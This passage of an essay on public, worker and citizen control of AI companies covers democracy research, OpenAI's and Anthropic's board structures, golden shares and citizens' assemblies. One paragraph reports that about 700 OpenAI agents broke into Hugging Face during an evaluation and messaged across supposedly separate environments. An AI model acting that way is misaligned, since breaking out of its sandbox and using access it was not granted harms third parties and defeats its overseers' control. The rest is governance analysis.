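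The theorem fails in much the same way as the simple consent model. If there is a 20% chance that one misleading source fools everybody, the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time. And if each voter is right with probability 0.4, adding voters makes things worse, so that a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. (Whether voters would understand questions about AI is a matter of their competence, and of how well AI can persuade them.)

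Hélène Landemore, one of the theorists who proposed governing AI through citizens chosen by lottery, makes a different epistemic argument in her 2013 book *Democratic Reason*, based more on the differences between people than on their number. In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page had used a mathematical model of problem-solving to show that a varied group picked at random can beat a group of the best individual solvers. The best solvers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place, whereas someone in a varied group usually sees a way forward. Landemore concludes that including everyone, or a random sample, is the most practical way to get this variety into politics.

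Critics have attacked both steps. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem follows almost trivially from its assumptions, and that we can learn nothing from it about real groups. Jason Brennan, a philosopher who favours giving more weight to informed voters, objects that real voters lack useful variety because they share systematic mistakes. The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing and will recognise a better solution when they see it. That is reasonable for engineers fixing a bridge, but not for people whose aims conflict, such as an executive and the politician he wants to spy on.

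The critics seem right that this doesn't show the public would run an AI company better than its managers. But preventing misuse requires much less. People with a veto can notice that a proposal would let the executive spy on his opponents without knowing the best policy for releasing models, and a group that includes some of those opponents is quite likely to notice.

### Values and lock-in

80,000 Hours also argues that even a competent, well-meaning ruling group that never abused anybody shouldn't control the future, because a few people hold only a few of the values that humans care about. If the Romans or the Victorians had been able to make their moral views permanent, their blind spots would have become permanent too. People corrected some of those blind spots by disagreeing, trying other ways of living, and eventually winning the argument.

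Misuse of powerful institutions is more worrying with AI than with earlier technology mainly because of the risk of lock-in, where one group's rule becomes practically impossible to reverse. Human dictators die, and their successors often change course. 80,000 Hours suggests that a government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values indefinitely, and that a single world power would have no outside enemy to bring it down.

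The argument isn't decisive. In the profile, Hadshar grants that rulers who cared about finding out what is right might reflect more than the public does, though from a narrow range of experience. A majority can also entrench its mistakes by writing them into a constitution or into the instructions of every AI model. So sharing power among more people reduces the risk of lock-in only if those people can still change their minds. A citizens' vote that permanently fixed the values of all future AI would itself be democratic, but it would leave citizens no say over those values afterwards.

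*Organisation-Level Lock-In Risk Interventions* (alamerton, 2025) argues that executives who win a race for dominance will want to keep their position, and proposes rotating leadership and decentralising decisions. It presents this as speculation after about five hours' thought. Rotation can also increase the risk that someone tries to seize power. If 5% of leaders would try to seize lasting power given the chance, one leader who stays for 40 years poses a 5% risk, while ten leaders who take turns pose about a 40% risk that at least one will try. Rotation helps if other checks can restrain a bad leader until their term ends, but without those checks it gives more people a chance to take power permanently.

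### What happened where control was wider

Political scientists have studied for decades whether democratic governments commit fewer abuses against their own people. They usually compare countries on two scales. The Polity scale scores political systems from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). The Political Terror Scale has five levels, from countries where torture and political imprisonment hardly ever happen to countries where leaders terrorise the whole population. Coders assign these levels from yearly reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department.

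Democracies repress less on average, but partial democratisation seems to do little to reduce repression. *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights* (Davenport and Armstrong, 2004) examined the years from 1976 to 1996 with methods that allow for thresholds and curves. It found that more democracy made no difference to human rights violations until a country passed a certain level, after which violations fell roughly in line with each further step. Rivera Celestino puts that threshold at 8 on the Polity scale, higher than the 6 at which many researchers start to call a country a democracy.

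Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a starker result with data up to 2001. They used a country's political institutions in one year to predict its terror score five years later, controlling for its current score, its population and whether it was at war. Across 1,384 observations, reaching the top mark on several components of democracy at once predicted less repression, above all when those components were free competition between parties and firm limits on the executive. Neither a country's overall democracy score nor its passing the usual cut-off of 6 predicted significantly less repression. Countries with fully competitive elections but without the top mark for either party competition or limits on the executive tended to do worse. Most of these were in Latin America, but they also included Thailand and Ghana.

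*Peace by Piece*, by Armstrong and Davenport, uses data from 144 countries to try to separate three ways democracy might restrain a government. Voters can punish leaders, institutions can block them, and habits of compromise can make force seem unnecessary. Blocking predicted restraint better than punishment or compromise did, though competition between parties was the best single predictor. No institution made a meaningful difference by itself. These results broadly support the consent model, in which stopping an act beforehand is worth more than a threat to punish it. They also suggest that an AI company would probably be no safer if it only added one public seat to its board.

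Moving towards democracy can be dangerous for a while. Davenport compared 137 countries in *The Promise of Democratic Pacification* and found that democracy reduces repression but democratisation tends to increase it, especially political restrictions. Political Violence at Glance's *Does Democracy Constrain Rulers or Pacify Dissidents?* (2015) gives the example of Morocco, where a constitutional referendum and parliamentary elections in 2011 did not lessen repression. Partial openings like this may encourage people to protest while leaving the government free to use force against them.

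A democratic opening can bring more arrests in a moderately repressive country and still be the most likely way for a campaign of mass torture to end. *Stopping state repression* covers 239 sustained campaigns of severe repression between 1976 and 2006, and finds that democratisation is associated with their ending, while almost nothing else is. According to the Center for Political Studies, the researchers used 2,527 yearly observations and compared democratisation with alternatives that included military intervention, economic sanctions, public shaming and international law.

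In the *Book Talk* interview about their book on such campaigns, Davenport and Appel (2022) explain that outside pressure fails because a small, insular group decides to use violence and afterwards listens mainly to its own members. Anything that doesn't reach this group changes very little, so Appel prefers to prevent campaigns from starting. If AI executives or ministers behave in the same way, an independent member who is present when they first discuss an abuse may do more to prevent it than a large public that hears about it a year later.

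This evidence is limited because countries don't become democracies at random and the measures have problems. *When do democracies repress less* (2021) reports the criticism that Polity scores overlap with indicators of violent conflict. If a violent year lowers a country's democracy score by definition, part of the link between low scores and violence comes from the scoring.

Nobody is sure why democracy reduces repression. Political Violence at a Glance discusses whether it restrains rulers or calms dissidents. Davenport recalls activists who stopped organising protests after Barack Obama was elected because they wanted to give him a chance. He also raises the possibility that some democracies have less to repress because they got rid of their radicals earlier. If elections work by restraining rulers, a similar restraint might protect people from an executive with an AI workforce. But if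 they work mainly by keeping the public quiet, rulers with capable AI could still abuse people whenever they had a reason to, and a calm public might be slower to notice.

### Coups and slower decline

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who maintain a widely used list of coups, count nearly 500 attempts since 1950. About half succeeded, but almost none of the successes were in long-established democracies. Most of those democracies are also rich, however, and Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the protection comes from democracy and how much from wealth.

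The failed coup in Algiers in April 1961 shows how the protection can work. Four retired French generals seized the city to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating Algerian independence. De Gaulle went on the air and ordered soldiers not to obey the generals. Many conscripts heard him on transistor radios and refused to follow their officers because they saw the elected president as the legitimate authority. The coup collapsed within days.

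In recent decades, elected leaders have more often weakened democracy from within, by packing courts, intimidating the press and ignoring parliaments. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from thousands of country experts, collected by V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg. It counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 were becoming more democratic, down from 27. When countries are weighted by the size of their economies, the world's average level of democracy has fallen by over 36% since 2000. This is the report's most worrying average for AI, because the most capable AI is likely to be in large economies.

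The United States, where several frontier developers are based, is their most striking case. They no longer class it as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. Their measure of how well Congress constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century, while their measures of elections stayed stable. If this is right, Americans kept their power to remove a president but lost much of the power to block one between elections, which was the more valuable of the two in the research on repression.

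Expert ratings of democracy can shift with the experts' mood. Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, show far less democratic decline around the world. Even if they are right, a democracy's checks depend partly on people choosing to use them. An AI company's charter would have the same weakness, because a board with the right to dismiss the chief executive may choose not to.

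### One person and the nuclear arsenal

Democracies sometimes deliberately leave extreme power with one person. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers may join the call, but he doesn't need the agreement of Congress, the vice president or the secretary of defense. Officers check that the order really comes from him and pass it on to the crews. At least two members of a missile crew have to act together to launch, but no such rule applies to the president's decision.

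The US president's control over the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, President Harry Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his express approval. This moved the decision from generals to an elected civilian, in effect adding a veto. Over the following years, as missiles cut the time for a response to minutes, the president's veto became a power to order a nuclear strike without anyone else being able to veto it.

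Some military officers and elected officials have questioned the lack of checks on a US president's power to order a nuclear strike. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. In 1974, during Richard Nixon's last days in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. He had no legal power to block such an order, so his precaution depended on generals being willing to stretch the rules. Since 2016, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey have tried without success to pass a law requiring Congress to declare war before a president could use nuclear weapons first.

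No president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, but this doesn't show that the system is safe, because only 14 people have held this power since then. If each had a 5% chance of ordering an unjustified strike at some point, which would be an unacceptable risk, there would still be about a 49% chance that none of them did.

The usual argument for giving one person sole authority is urgency. That is a reasonable argument when missiles are already in the air, but it doesn't justify letting one person start a nuclear war when no attack is under way. The law could treat these two decisions differently, and rules for AI could make the same distinction. Larkspur could let its duty officer defend a hospital at once and report afterwards, but require eight approvals out of ten before anyone used the model against a new target. Leaders will have an incentive to describe as many decisions as possible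 as urgent, so someone else should decide which ones are.

### The objection from economic power

Even a healthy democracy may not control the people who own its economy. According to 80,000 Hours, the three richest men in the world had around $1 trillion between them in 2025, and they acquired it without abolishing elections. If voters haven't managed to restrain oil companies, banks or social media platforms, a sceptic may doubt that they would restrain companies that own transformative AI.

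In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) draws on Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, to note that large technology companies can move between jurisdictions, while the agencies that pursue them are small, fragmented and confined to their own. Governments also buy surveillance and security systems from these companies, which gives them their own reasons to keep the details secret. Veitch also argues that autonomous AI is moving outside the law altogether, because an AI agent is not a legal person, doesn't respond to punishment, and can't be classed as either legal or illegal. On his view, no government, democratic or authoritarian, can hold this power to account.

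The claim that AI escapes the law is weaker than the practical points about borders and secrecy, which are hard to answer. A dog, like an AI, isn't a legal person, and it can't understand a court order, but courts hold its owner responsible when it bites someone. Legislatures could likewise make companies liable for what their agents do. This becomes difficult if an agent has no identifiable owner and pays for its own computing, as some of the systems Veitch discusses might. At present, though, the most capable models run in data centres that belong to identifiable companies.

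Democracies have also restrained economic power more than the objection implies. The US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, and a government lawsuit led to the break-up of the telephone monopoly AT&T in the 1980s. Voters in rich countries won progressive taxes, public pensions and limits on working hours, all of which many owners opposed. The restraint was slow and partial, and often came after decades of harm.

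Selectorate theory offers one explanation for the gaps. A vote makes a citizen part of the coalition a president needs to stay in power, but not the one a chief executive needs. When governments leave a company's decisions to its owners, a larger electorate does nothing to restrain those decisions. This supports giving the public control rights inside AI companies. The theory also suggests that owners who were able to weaken regulation for decades will fight such a change just as hard, with more capable AI to help them.

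### Evidence from before AI

These cases all come from societies that ran on human labour. The French conscripts could refuse because the generals needed them to hold Algiers. Schlesinger's precaution would have depended on officers picking up a telephone. Even the rulers in the repression studies had to recruit, pay and trust large numbers of policemen and jailers. A constitution may look effective in such data partly because officials who disliked an order could cite the constitution as their reason to disobey.

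The record on coups therefore applies least well to transformative AI. Wealth and legitimacy may have protected democracies mainly by shaping what soldiers, officials and crowds were willing to do, which would matter much less to a small group with automated forces. The evidence that blocking works applies better, but only if the block can be enforced. A law that requires a legislature's approval before the army uses an AI system will restrain a president if the system won't run without that approval, or if people with the power to shut it down enforce the law. Otherwise, it may restrain the president less than a similar law did when presidents relied on officers who could refuse to break it.

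The data would also miss some abuses that AI makes easier. The Political Terror Scale records murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, so a government that used AI to read everyone's messages and quietly ruin its critics' careers might still get a good score. Evidence that democracies torture fewer people is only indirect evidence about whether they would refrain from this kind of surveillance and retaliation, particularly since voters might never find out about it.

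Timing is also a problem. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues chose a five-year gap because earlier work suggested that societies take about four or five years to respond in a stable way to a change in how they are governed. Competition between parties and firm limits on executives took much longer to establish than elections did. An AI company that gave the public a vote this year would start out much like the countries that had elections but had not yet established the other two.

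## How could the public or workers gain control over AI companies?

A company's directors hire and dismiss its chief executive, so controlling an AI company mostly means choosing its directors. No frontier developer lets workers or citizens, as such, elect directors. But OpenAI and Anthropic have given much of the power to choose them to bodies with a duty to a public mission, and both arrangements have changed a lot since 2023.

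### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which the nonprofit's board controlled. On paper, the board owed nothing to investors and could dismiss the chief executive whenever it liked. When it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). The board took Altman back, and its safety-focused members lost their seats.

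The employees could do this because OpenAI was worth little without them, and Microsoft had the money and chips to let them start again elsewhere. Many also held shares that they hoped to sell soon. Workers' power to refuse has traditionally restrained leaders, but these employees used it to protect their leader from the board that was supposed to restrain him.

Fortune compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it let an independent board look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in response. Unilever couldn't easily remove the board, so in 2022 it sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling the ice cream. The board kept its powers, but they no longer covered the Israeli business.

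OpenAI restructured on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. When the change took effect, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Although it holds a minority of the shares, the Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint every director of the Group and replace any of them at any time.

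The weakness is that the Foundation and the Group have almost the same directors, including Altman. Directors who approve a reckless plan at the Group are unlikely to overrule it at the Foundation. At the time of the restructuring, only Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, was to sit on the Foundation's board but not the Group's. OpenAI agreed to add a second such director within a year. By September 2026 it had not done so, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. The Foundation had meanwhile announced two new directors, the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY, who joined both boards. Both banks are OpenAI customers.

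The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure. The Group's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when making decisions about safety and security. The Foundation's committee can also halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for delays to models twice and met no pushback.

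The committee faced a harder test in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI staff had seen agents from supposedly separate environments exchanging messages as early as May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee, which consists of part-time board members. The campaign could not find any dedicated staff working for it.

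The same gaps could help an executive who wanted to misuse the agents, though nobody at OpenAI was trying to do so. Suppose Larkspur had OpenAI's structure, and its chief executive wanted to use the hacking model to spy on a politician. He wouldn't need to release anything, so a veto over releases wouldn't stop him. The committee might have a broader right to approve safety and security decisions, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly how far that right extends, and the committee couldn't object if it never heard about the spying.

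### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic relies on a trust instead of a parent nonprofit. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a body of five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and would eventually elect a majority of its board. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company. The latest is Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

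Anthropic went public in November 2026. The Trust holds one special share that elects four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains. The seven co-founders hold another special share, through Founder LLC, that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four founders can outvote all the ordinary shareholders on these matters. Google and Amazon each own a stake worth more than $100 billion, but the class of share meant for business partners like them carries no general vote.

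The trustees can't directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they could instead replace the directors they elect, and the new directors could use their majority on the board to dismiss him.

That majority depends on the trustees filling the board seats they elect. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of their four seats was vacant in early October. This left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie, so the Trust had temporarily lost its majority.

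It's also unclear who can overrule the Trust. The 2023 design included a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. But the trust agreement wasn't public in early October 2026, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had criticised Anthropic before the listing for never showing that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. After reading the prospectus, the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. If so, the Trust protects the mission from outside investors but gives much less protection against the founders.

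| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes directors? | The Foundation, for all of them | The Trust, for four of seven; the founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote for the rest |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The Group's board | The board |
| Who chooses the people at the top? | The Foundation's directors choose their successors | The trustees choose theirs, in consultation with the company |
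| What can ordinary shareholders do? | They appoint no directors | They have 49.9% of the general vote |

Neither arrangement is democratic under the Democracy Levels framework, since the public takes no part in either. The two US state attorneys general, who are elected, come closest to being public representatives. They may matter more than the boards because they can go to court to enforce OpenAI's promises and investors can't replace them.

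The main objection to all such structures is that investors, staff or founders will find a way round them, as they did in 2023. A charter could close some of these routes. Larkspur's, for example, could require outside consent before the company changed the charter or transferred its models, chips or key contracts to another firm. No charter can forbid people to resign, but as AI takes over more of the work, a mass resignation becomes less of a threat, and whoever legally owns the models and chips gains bargaining power. So a foundation like OpenAI's could be stronger against a popular chief executive in 2030 than it was in 2023, provided the chief executive doesn't control access to the models and chips.

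### Giving employees votes

In *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project suggests several ways to spread control rights beyond founders and investors:

- Employees could get shares with extra votes. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, did this when it went public in 2021, giving its employees' shares ten votes each.
- A stakeholder council, with a changing membership of experts and members of the public, could hold a seat on the board. Its decisions might or might not be binding.
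- Juries of experts could score the results of safety tests and say when a model has crossed a line.
- A perpetual purpose trust could own the company, as one now owns the clothing company Patagonia.
- An outside organisation could hold a golden share, which carries little or no money but lets its holder veto particular decisions.

These options would offer very different protection to the politician that Larkspur's chief executive wants to spy on. A jury that scores test results would never see the plan. The holder of a single council seat on a board of seven can lose every vote six to one, but would get the board's papers and hear the arguments, which could be enough to deter a plan that depends on nobody objecting. A bloc of employee votes could help to replace the directors, but only after the employees had found out about the plan.

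The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that employees can't always be relied on to act in the public interest, particularly when a small elite among them stands to become very rich. It also says companies should adopt such structures early, before powerful investors have something to lose. Its evidence that these structures work is thin, and consists mostly of the claim that seats for workers have been a great success in Germany.

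In large German companies, a supervisory board appoints, oversees and can dismiss the managers. Workers elect a third of its members in companies with more than 500 employees and half in companies with more than 2,000, though shareholders keep a casting vote in the latter.

The best study of how workers' board seats affect companies is *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining. Germany had required even small stock corporations to give workers a third of the board seats. In August 1994 it dropped this requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but older ones still had to comply. The economists compared corporations founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after. They used companies of another legal form, which the reform didn't affect, to account for differences between older and younger firms.

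Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found that companies with worker directors had more capital, both in total and per worker, although many economists had expected owners to invest less if workers could claim more of the returns. These companies also outsourced less of their production. They didn't pay noticeably higher wages, and there was no clear effect on profits. This is good evidence against the claim that board seats for workers would ruin an AI company, but it isn't evidence that they would make the company more careful. If anything, a developer that invested more would buy more chips and might go faster.

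The study also doesn't address abuse, and the best-known German case is discouraging. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had put software that cheated emissions tests in about 11 million diesel cars. Workers' representatives held half of the 20 seats on its supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony, which has a fifth of the shareholder votes, held two more, so workers and the public together had a majority. The cheating still went on for years until American regulators uncovered it. Sitting on the board didn't help these directors discover it, though we don't know what they would have done if they had.

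Workers have sometimes stopped projects without board seats. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. However, it kept this promise only as long as management found it useful. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped the promise about weapons.

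### When the workers are no longer needed

A protest like the one over Project Maven loses its force once AI can do the engineers' work, but a legal right for workers to elect directors would remain. This is the best argument for giving workers formal rights now, while they still have the bargaining power to get them.

Workers' formal rights can also lapse as the workforce shrinks. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi. Under German rules, they would elect half of a supervisory board. If AI let the company run with 1,000 people, they would elect a third, and with 400 they would elect nobody. To prevent this, the law would have to guarantee workers a fixed number of seats regardless of staff size.

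Even then, a few hundred rich employees whom the chief executive had chosen to keep would be a poor substitute for the public. If Larkspur ended up with 20 employees who elected three of its seven directors, only slightly more people would share control. Some of the employees' seats could pass to people outside the company as the staff shrinks. For example, a citizens' panel could take over one seat each time the workforce halves. None of the Collective Intelligence Project's proposals does this, but it would keep the number of people with a say from falling along with the number of jobs.

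### Bargaining over data

Users and writers also supply data that AI companies need. In 2018 Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl proposed organisations that would negotiate over data on behalf of many people, much as unions negotiate over wages. One person withholding her messages or photographs has no effect on a developer, but ten million people doing so together might. They could demand conditions as well as payment, such as a ban on selling the resulting model for domestic surveillance.

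So far, collective action over data has mostly produced money. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors gained no say over what Anthropic does with its models. Film and television writers who went on strike in 2023 won limits on how studios could use AI in their work, but their leverage came from their labour, because studios still needed scripts.

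Data probably loses its bargaining value even sooner than labour does. Companies can't remove the influence of most of the data they have already used from their models, and models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote or from tasks that a computer can check. Fresh data on how people use AI at work may stay valuable for longer. But a union of users would have to agree a contract while companies still want that data, with conditions that remain binding afterwards. A contract wouldn't stop secret abuse, though it might give users the right to sue and to see documents.

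### Shares for the public

If AI companies won't need workers or users for long, the public could instead own part of the companies. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce an American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, the act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the shares of the largest AI companies. The government would get votes and seats on their boards, and citizens would get direct payments.

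OpenAI has its own, much smaller version. In 2025 Altman reportedly raised the idea of giving the government shares for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would pay Americans directly. By July 2026 the talks concerned a 5% stake. That was worth nearly $43 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*, or roughly $125 for each American. Altman wanted his competitors to contribute 5% as well. The talks were still at an early stage, none of the other companies had said whether it would take part, and the fund would probably have needed an act of Congress. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, noted that Altman's earlier suggestions of public equity didn't include the board positions that Sanders wants.

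The companies' existing voting rules complicate both plans. At OpenAI, only the Foundation appoints directors, so a government with 5% of ordinary shares would appoint none. At Anthropic, ordinary shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote. If Sanders's tax gave the government half of those shares and nothing else changed, the government would have about 25% of that vote and the founders could still outvote it. A law meant to give the public control would therefore have to override the special shares, which would be a much bigger legal fight than the tax itself.

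In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that companies should develop AGI under ordinary corporate law and government regulation, while people and governments all over the world can buy shares in them. He argues that this would be more inclusive than a secret national project, though he doesn't claim that it is ideal. He also argues that it could start soon because courts and investors already understand property rights in companies.

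Anthropic's listing has moved some way towards this model. Anybody with a brokerage account can own part of the company, but the founders and the Trust still control it. Even if every share carried an equal vote, someone who put $1,000 into a company worth $1.5 trillion would have less than a billionth of the votes, and someone with no savings would have none. Open investment spreads income rights widely among people with money, but control rights go mostly to people with a great deal of it. Foreign governments that bought large stakes might check the host government to some extent.

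Full nationalisation is the most far-reaching option. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that no start-up could safely handle AI far more capable than people, and predicted that the US government would take charge of a national project by 2027 or 2028. Nationalisation would take power away from executives, but it would also put the most capable AI under the same chain of command as the army and the police, and end the competition that now lets customers, staff and officials turn to another company.

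### A stake, a vote and a veto

Suppose that Larkspur makes $20 billion a year in profit and pays it all out as dividends. Its chief executive has two plans. He wants to sell the hacking model to a foreign defence ministry with its safeguards removed, and he wants to use it himself to spy on a politician. A public fund could hold any of the following:

| What the fund holds | Income per year | Could it stop the sale? | Could it stop the spying? |
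|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of shares, no votes | $1 billion | No | No |
| 5% of shares, with votes | $1 billion | Rarely, by helping to replace directors | No, unless someone finds out |
| A golden share | Nothing | Yes, if such sales are on the list | Only if the model can't run without the fund's approval |

The first holding pays each of 250 million adults $4 a year. It does not affect either plan, although the money may be worth having for other reasons.

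The fund's votes add less influence than one might expect. Shareholders elect directors and approve a few major changes, but they don't vote on whether to serve particular customers. With the fund's 5%, its candidates for director need just over 47% of the other votes instead of just over 50%, which could decide a close contest. If Larkspur's founders had a special share like Anthropic's, the fund would have only about 2.5% of the vote, and the founders would win even if every other shareholder backed the fund. Norway's oil fund, one of the largest shareholders in the world, voted against Elon Musk's pay packages at Tesla in 2024 and 2025 and lost both times.

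Some public stakes come with even less control. When the US government took nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it became the largest shareholder, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The stake was soon worth five times what the government had paid (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*), but it gave the public almost no say in how Intel is run.

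A golden share can stop the sale because the sale can be included in the list of decisions that need the shareholder's consent. Larkspur's charter might require the fund's consent to supply any armed force or police service with a model without safeguards, to move the model to another company, or to change whose instructions the model follows. The United States obtained a similar veto through a golden share in U.S. Steel when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the steelmaker in 2025. Within months, officials used it to stop U.S. Steel from winding down work at a plant in Illinois. But a steel plant is hard to close in secret, while Larkspur's chief executive could start spying with a few keystrokes. To stop him, the veto would have to be enforced on the company's computers as well as in board decisions. For example, the computers could require a second password held by somebody he can't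 dismiss, and outside auditors could check that nobody has bypassed it.

The fund could hold both a golden share, which would let it veto certain decisions, and ordinary shares, which would mainly give the public part of the profits. A politician who wanted to protect the public against misuse of an AI company would therefore be wrong to offer them 5% of its ordinary shares for that purpose.

### The state as shareholder

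Once the state earns money from AI companies, it may want them to grow faster than is safe. The Decoder also warns that a government with a large stake would be tempted to rescue a failing AI company with public money, as governments rescued banks in 2008.

The larger the state's stake in an AI company, the more reason it has to protect the company's profits. The US government already collects $21 in tax on every $100 of taxable corporate profit, leaving $79 for the owners. A 5% stake would give it a claim on about $4 more, which would barely strengthen its existing motive. A 50% stake like the one Sanders proposes would raise its total claim to about $60, making it much harder for the government to order a six-month pause. Sending the money directly to citizens wouldn't solve the problem, because voters would then have the same motive. In Alaska, where an oil fund pays every resident a dividend,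 Mike Dunleavy became governor in 2018 after promising much larger payments. A golden share avoids this problem almost entirely because it pays nothing.

The golden share does not, however, stop the state from gaining the power the company loses. If the customer for Larkspur's unsafeguarded model were the fund's own government, a minister who controlled the golden share would approve the sale. He could also threaten to block routine decisions until the company did him a favour. Such a power can be personal, as at U.S. Steel, whose charter gives the golden share's main consent rights to Donald Trump or someone he designates for as long as he is president. The Decoder notes that a stake in OpenAI could likewise let the administration extend its influence over the industry without going through Congress.

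Wilkins and Tucker don't think this is a reason to give up on public ownership. They point out that governments across Europe and Asia own parts of large companies, and they see the real issue as whether the public gets a meaningful say in what AI companies do. The Trump administration now has stakes in more than two dozen companies, and they criticise it for acquiring them with little or no public debate. That criticism seems right, but public debate before a purchase doesn't restrain how a minister votes the government's shares five years later.

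The law could give the veto to a body that ministers don't control. Larkspur's golden share might belong to a body of nine people. A two-thirds majority of the legislature would appoint three, the courts would appoint three, and a lottery among citizens would select three. Any four members could block a listed decision, and a citizens' assembly could also help write the list of decisions that need consent. No minister could dismiss the members, and they would own no shares in the company themselves. They could refuse both the chief executive and the president, though both would still try to influence appointments.

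## Can citizens' assemblies make binding decisions about AI?

If ministers shouldn't choose the people who hold a veto over an AI company, a lottery is the simplest alternative, because nobody can use it to appoint their friends. Governments already use lotteries to fill citizens' assemblies. According to DemocracyNext's *AI Governance*, the OECD had counted almost 600 of these assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to drug policy. Most only gave advice. An assembly can make a binding decision only if a law, a contract or a company charter obliges somebody to carry it out, and creating that obligation has proved much harder than running the assembly.

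### From invitation to vote

Suppose a legislature wants to know whether AI companies should be allowed to sell police forces hacking models with the safeguards removed. It hires an independent organiser, who posts invitations to 20,000 random addresses. Perhaps 1,000 people volunteer and give their age, sex, region and level of education. The organiser then fills 100 seats by stratified selection, a second lottery among these volunteers with quotas that make the members match the census.

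The organiser pays the members, since otherwise few people with weekend jobs could come. British Columbia paid C$150 a day in 2004. The members spend the first few weekends listening to experts, companies, police officers and civil liberties groups, and they can ask for additional witnesses. They then deliberate at small tables, each with a facilitator who stops anyone from dominating, and draft recommendations. Finally, they vote and give a report to the legislature, which in a well-run process has promised to reply by a fixed date.

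In the Denizen podcast episode *Citizens Assemblies*, Claudia Chwalisz, founder of the non-profit DemocracyNext, points out that assembly members, unlike legislators, don't have to seek re-election or pay for a campaign, so lobbyists have less to offer them. Members could still be bribed or misled by a briefing. Somebody also has to check the lottery that selects them. In 2018 Ireland removed seven members of its assembly after learning that a recruiter had found them through personal contacts.

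### What a sample of 100 can and can't represent

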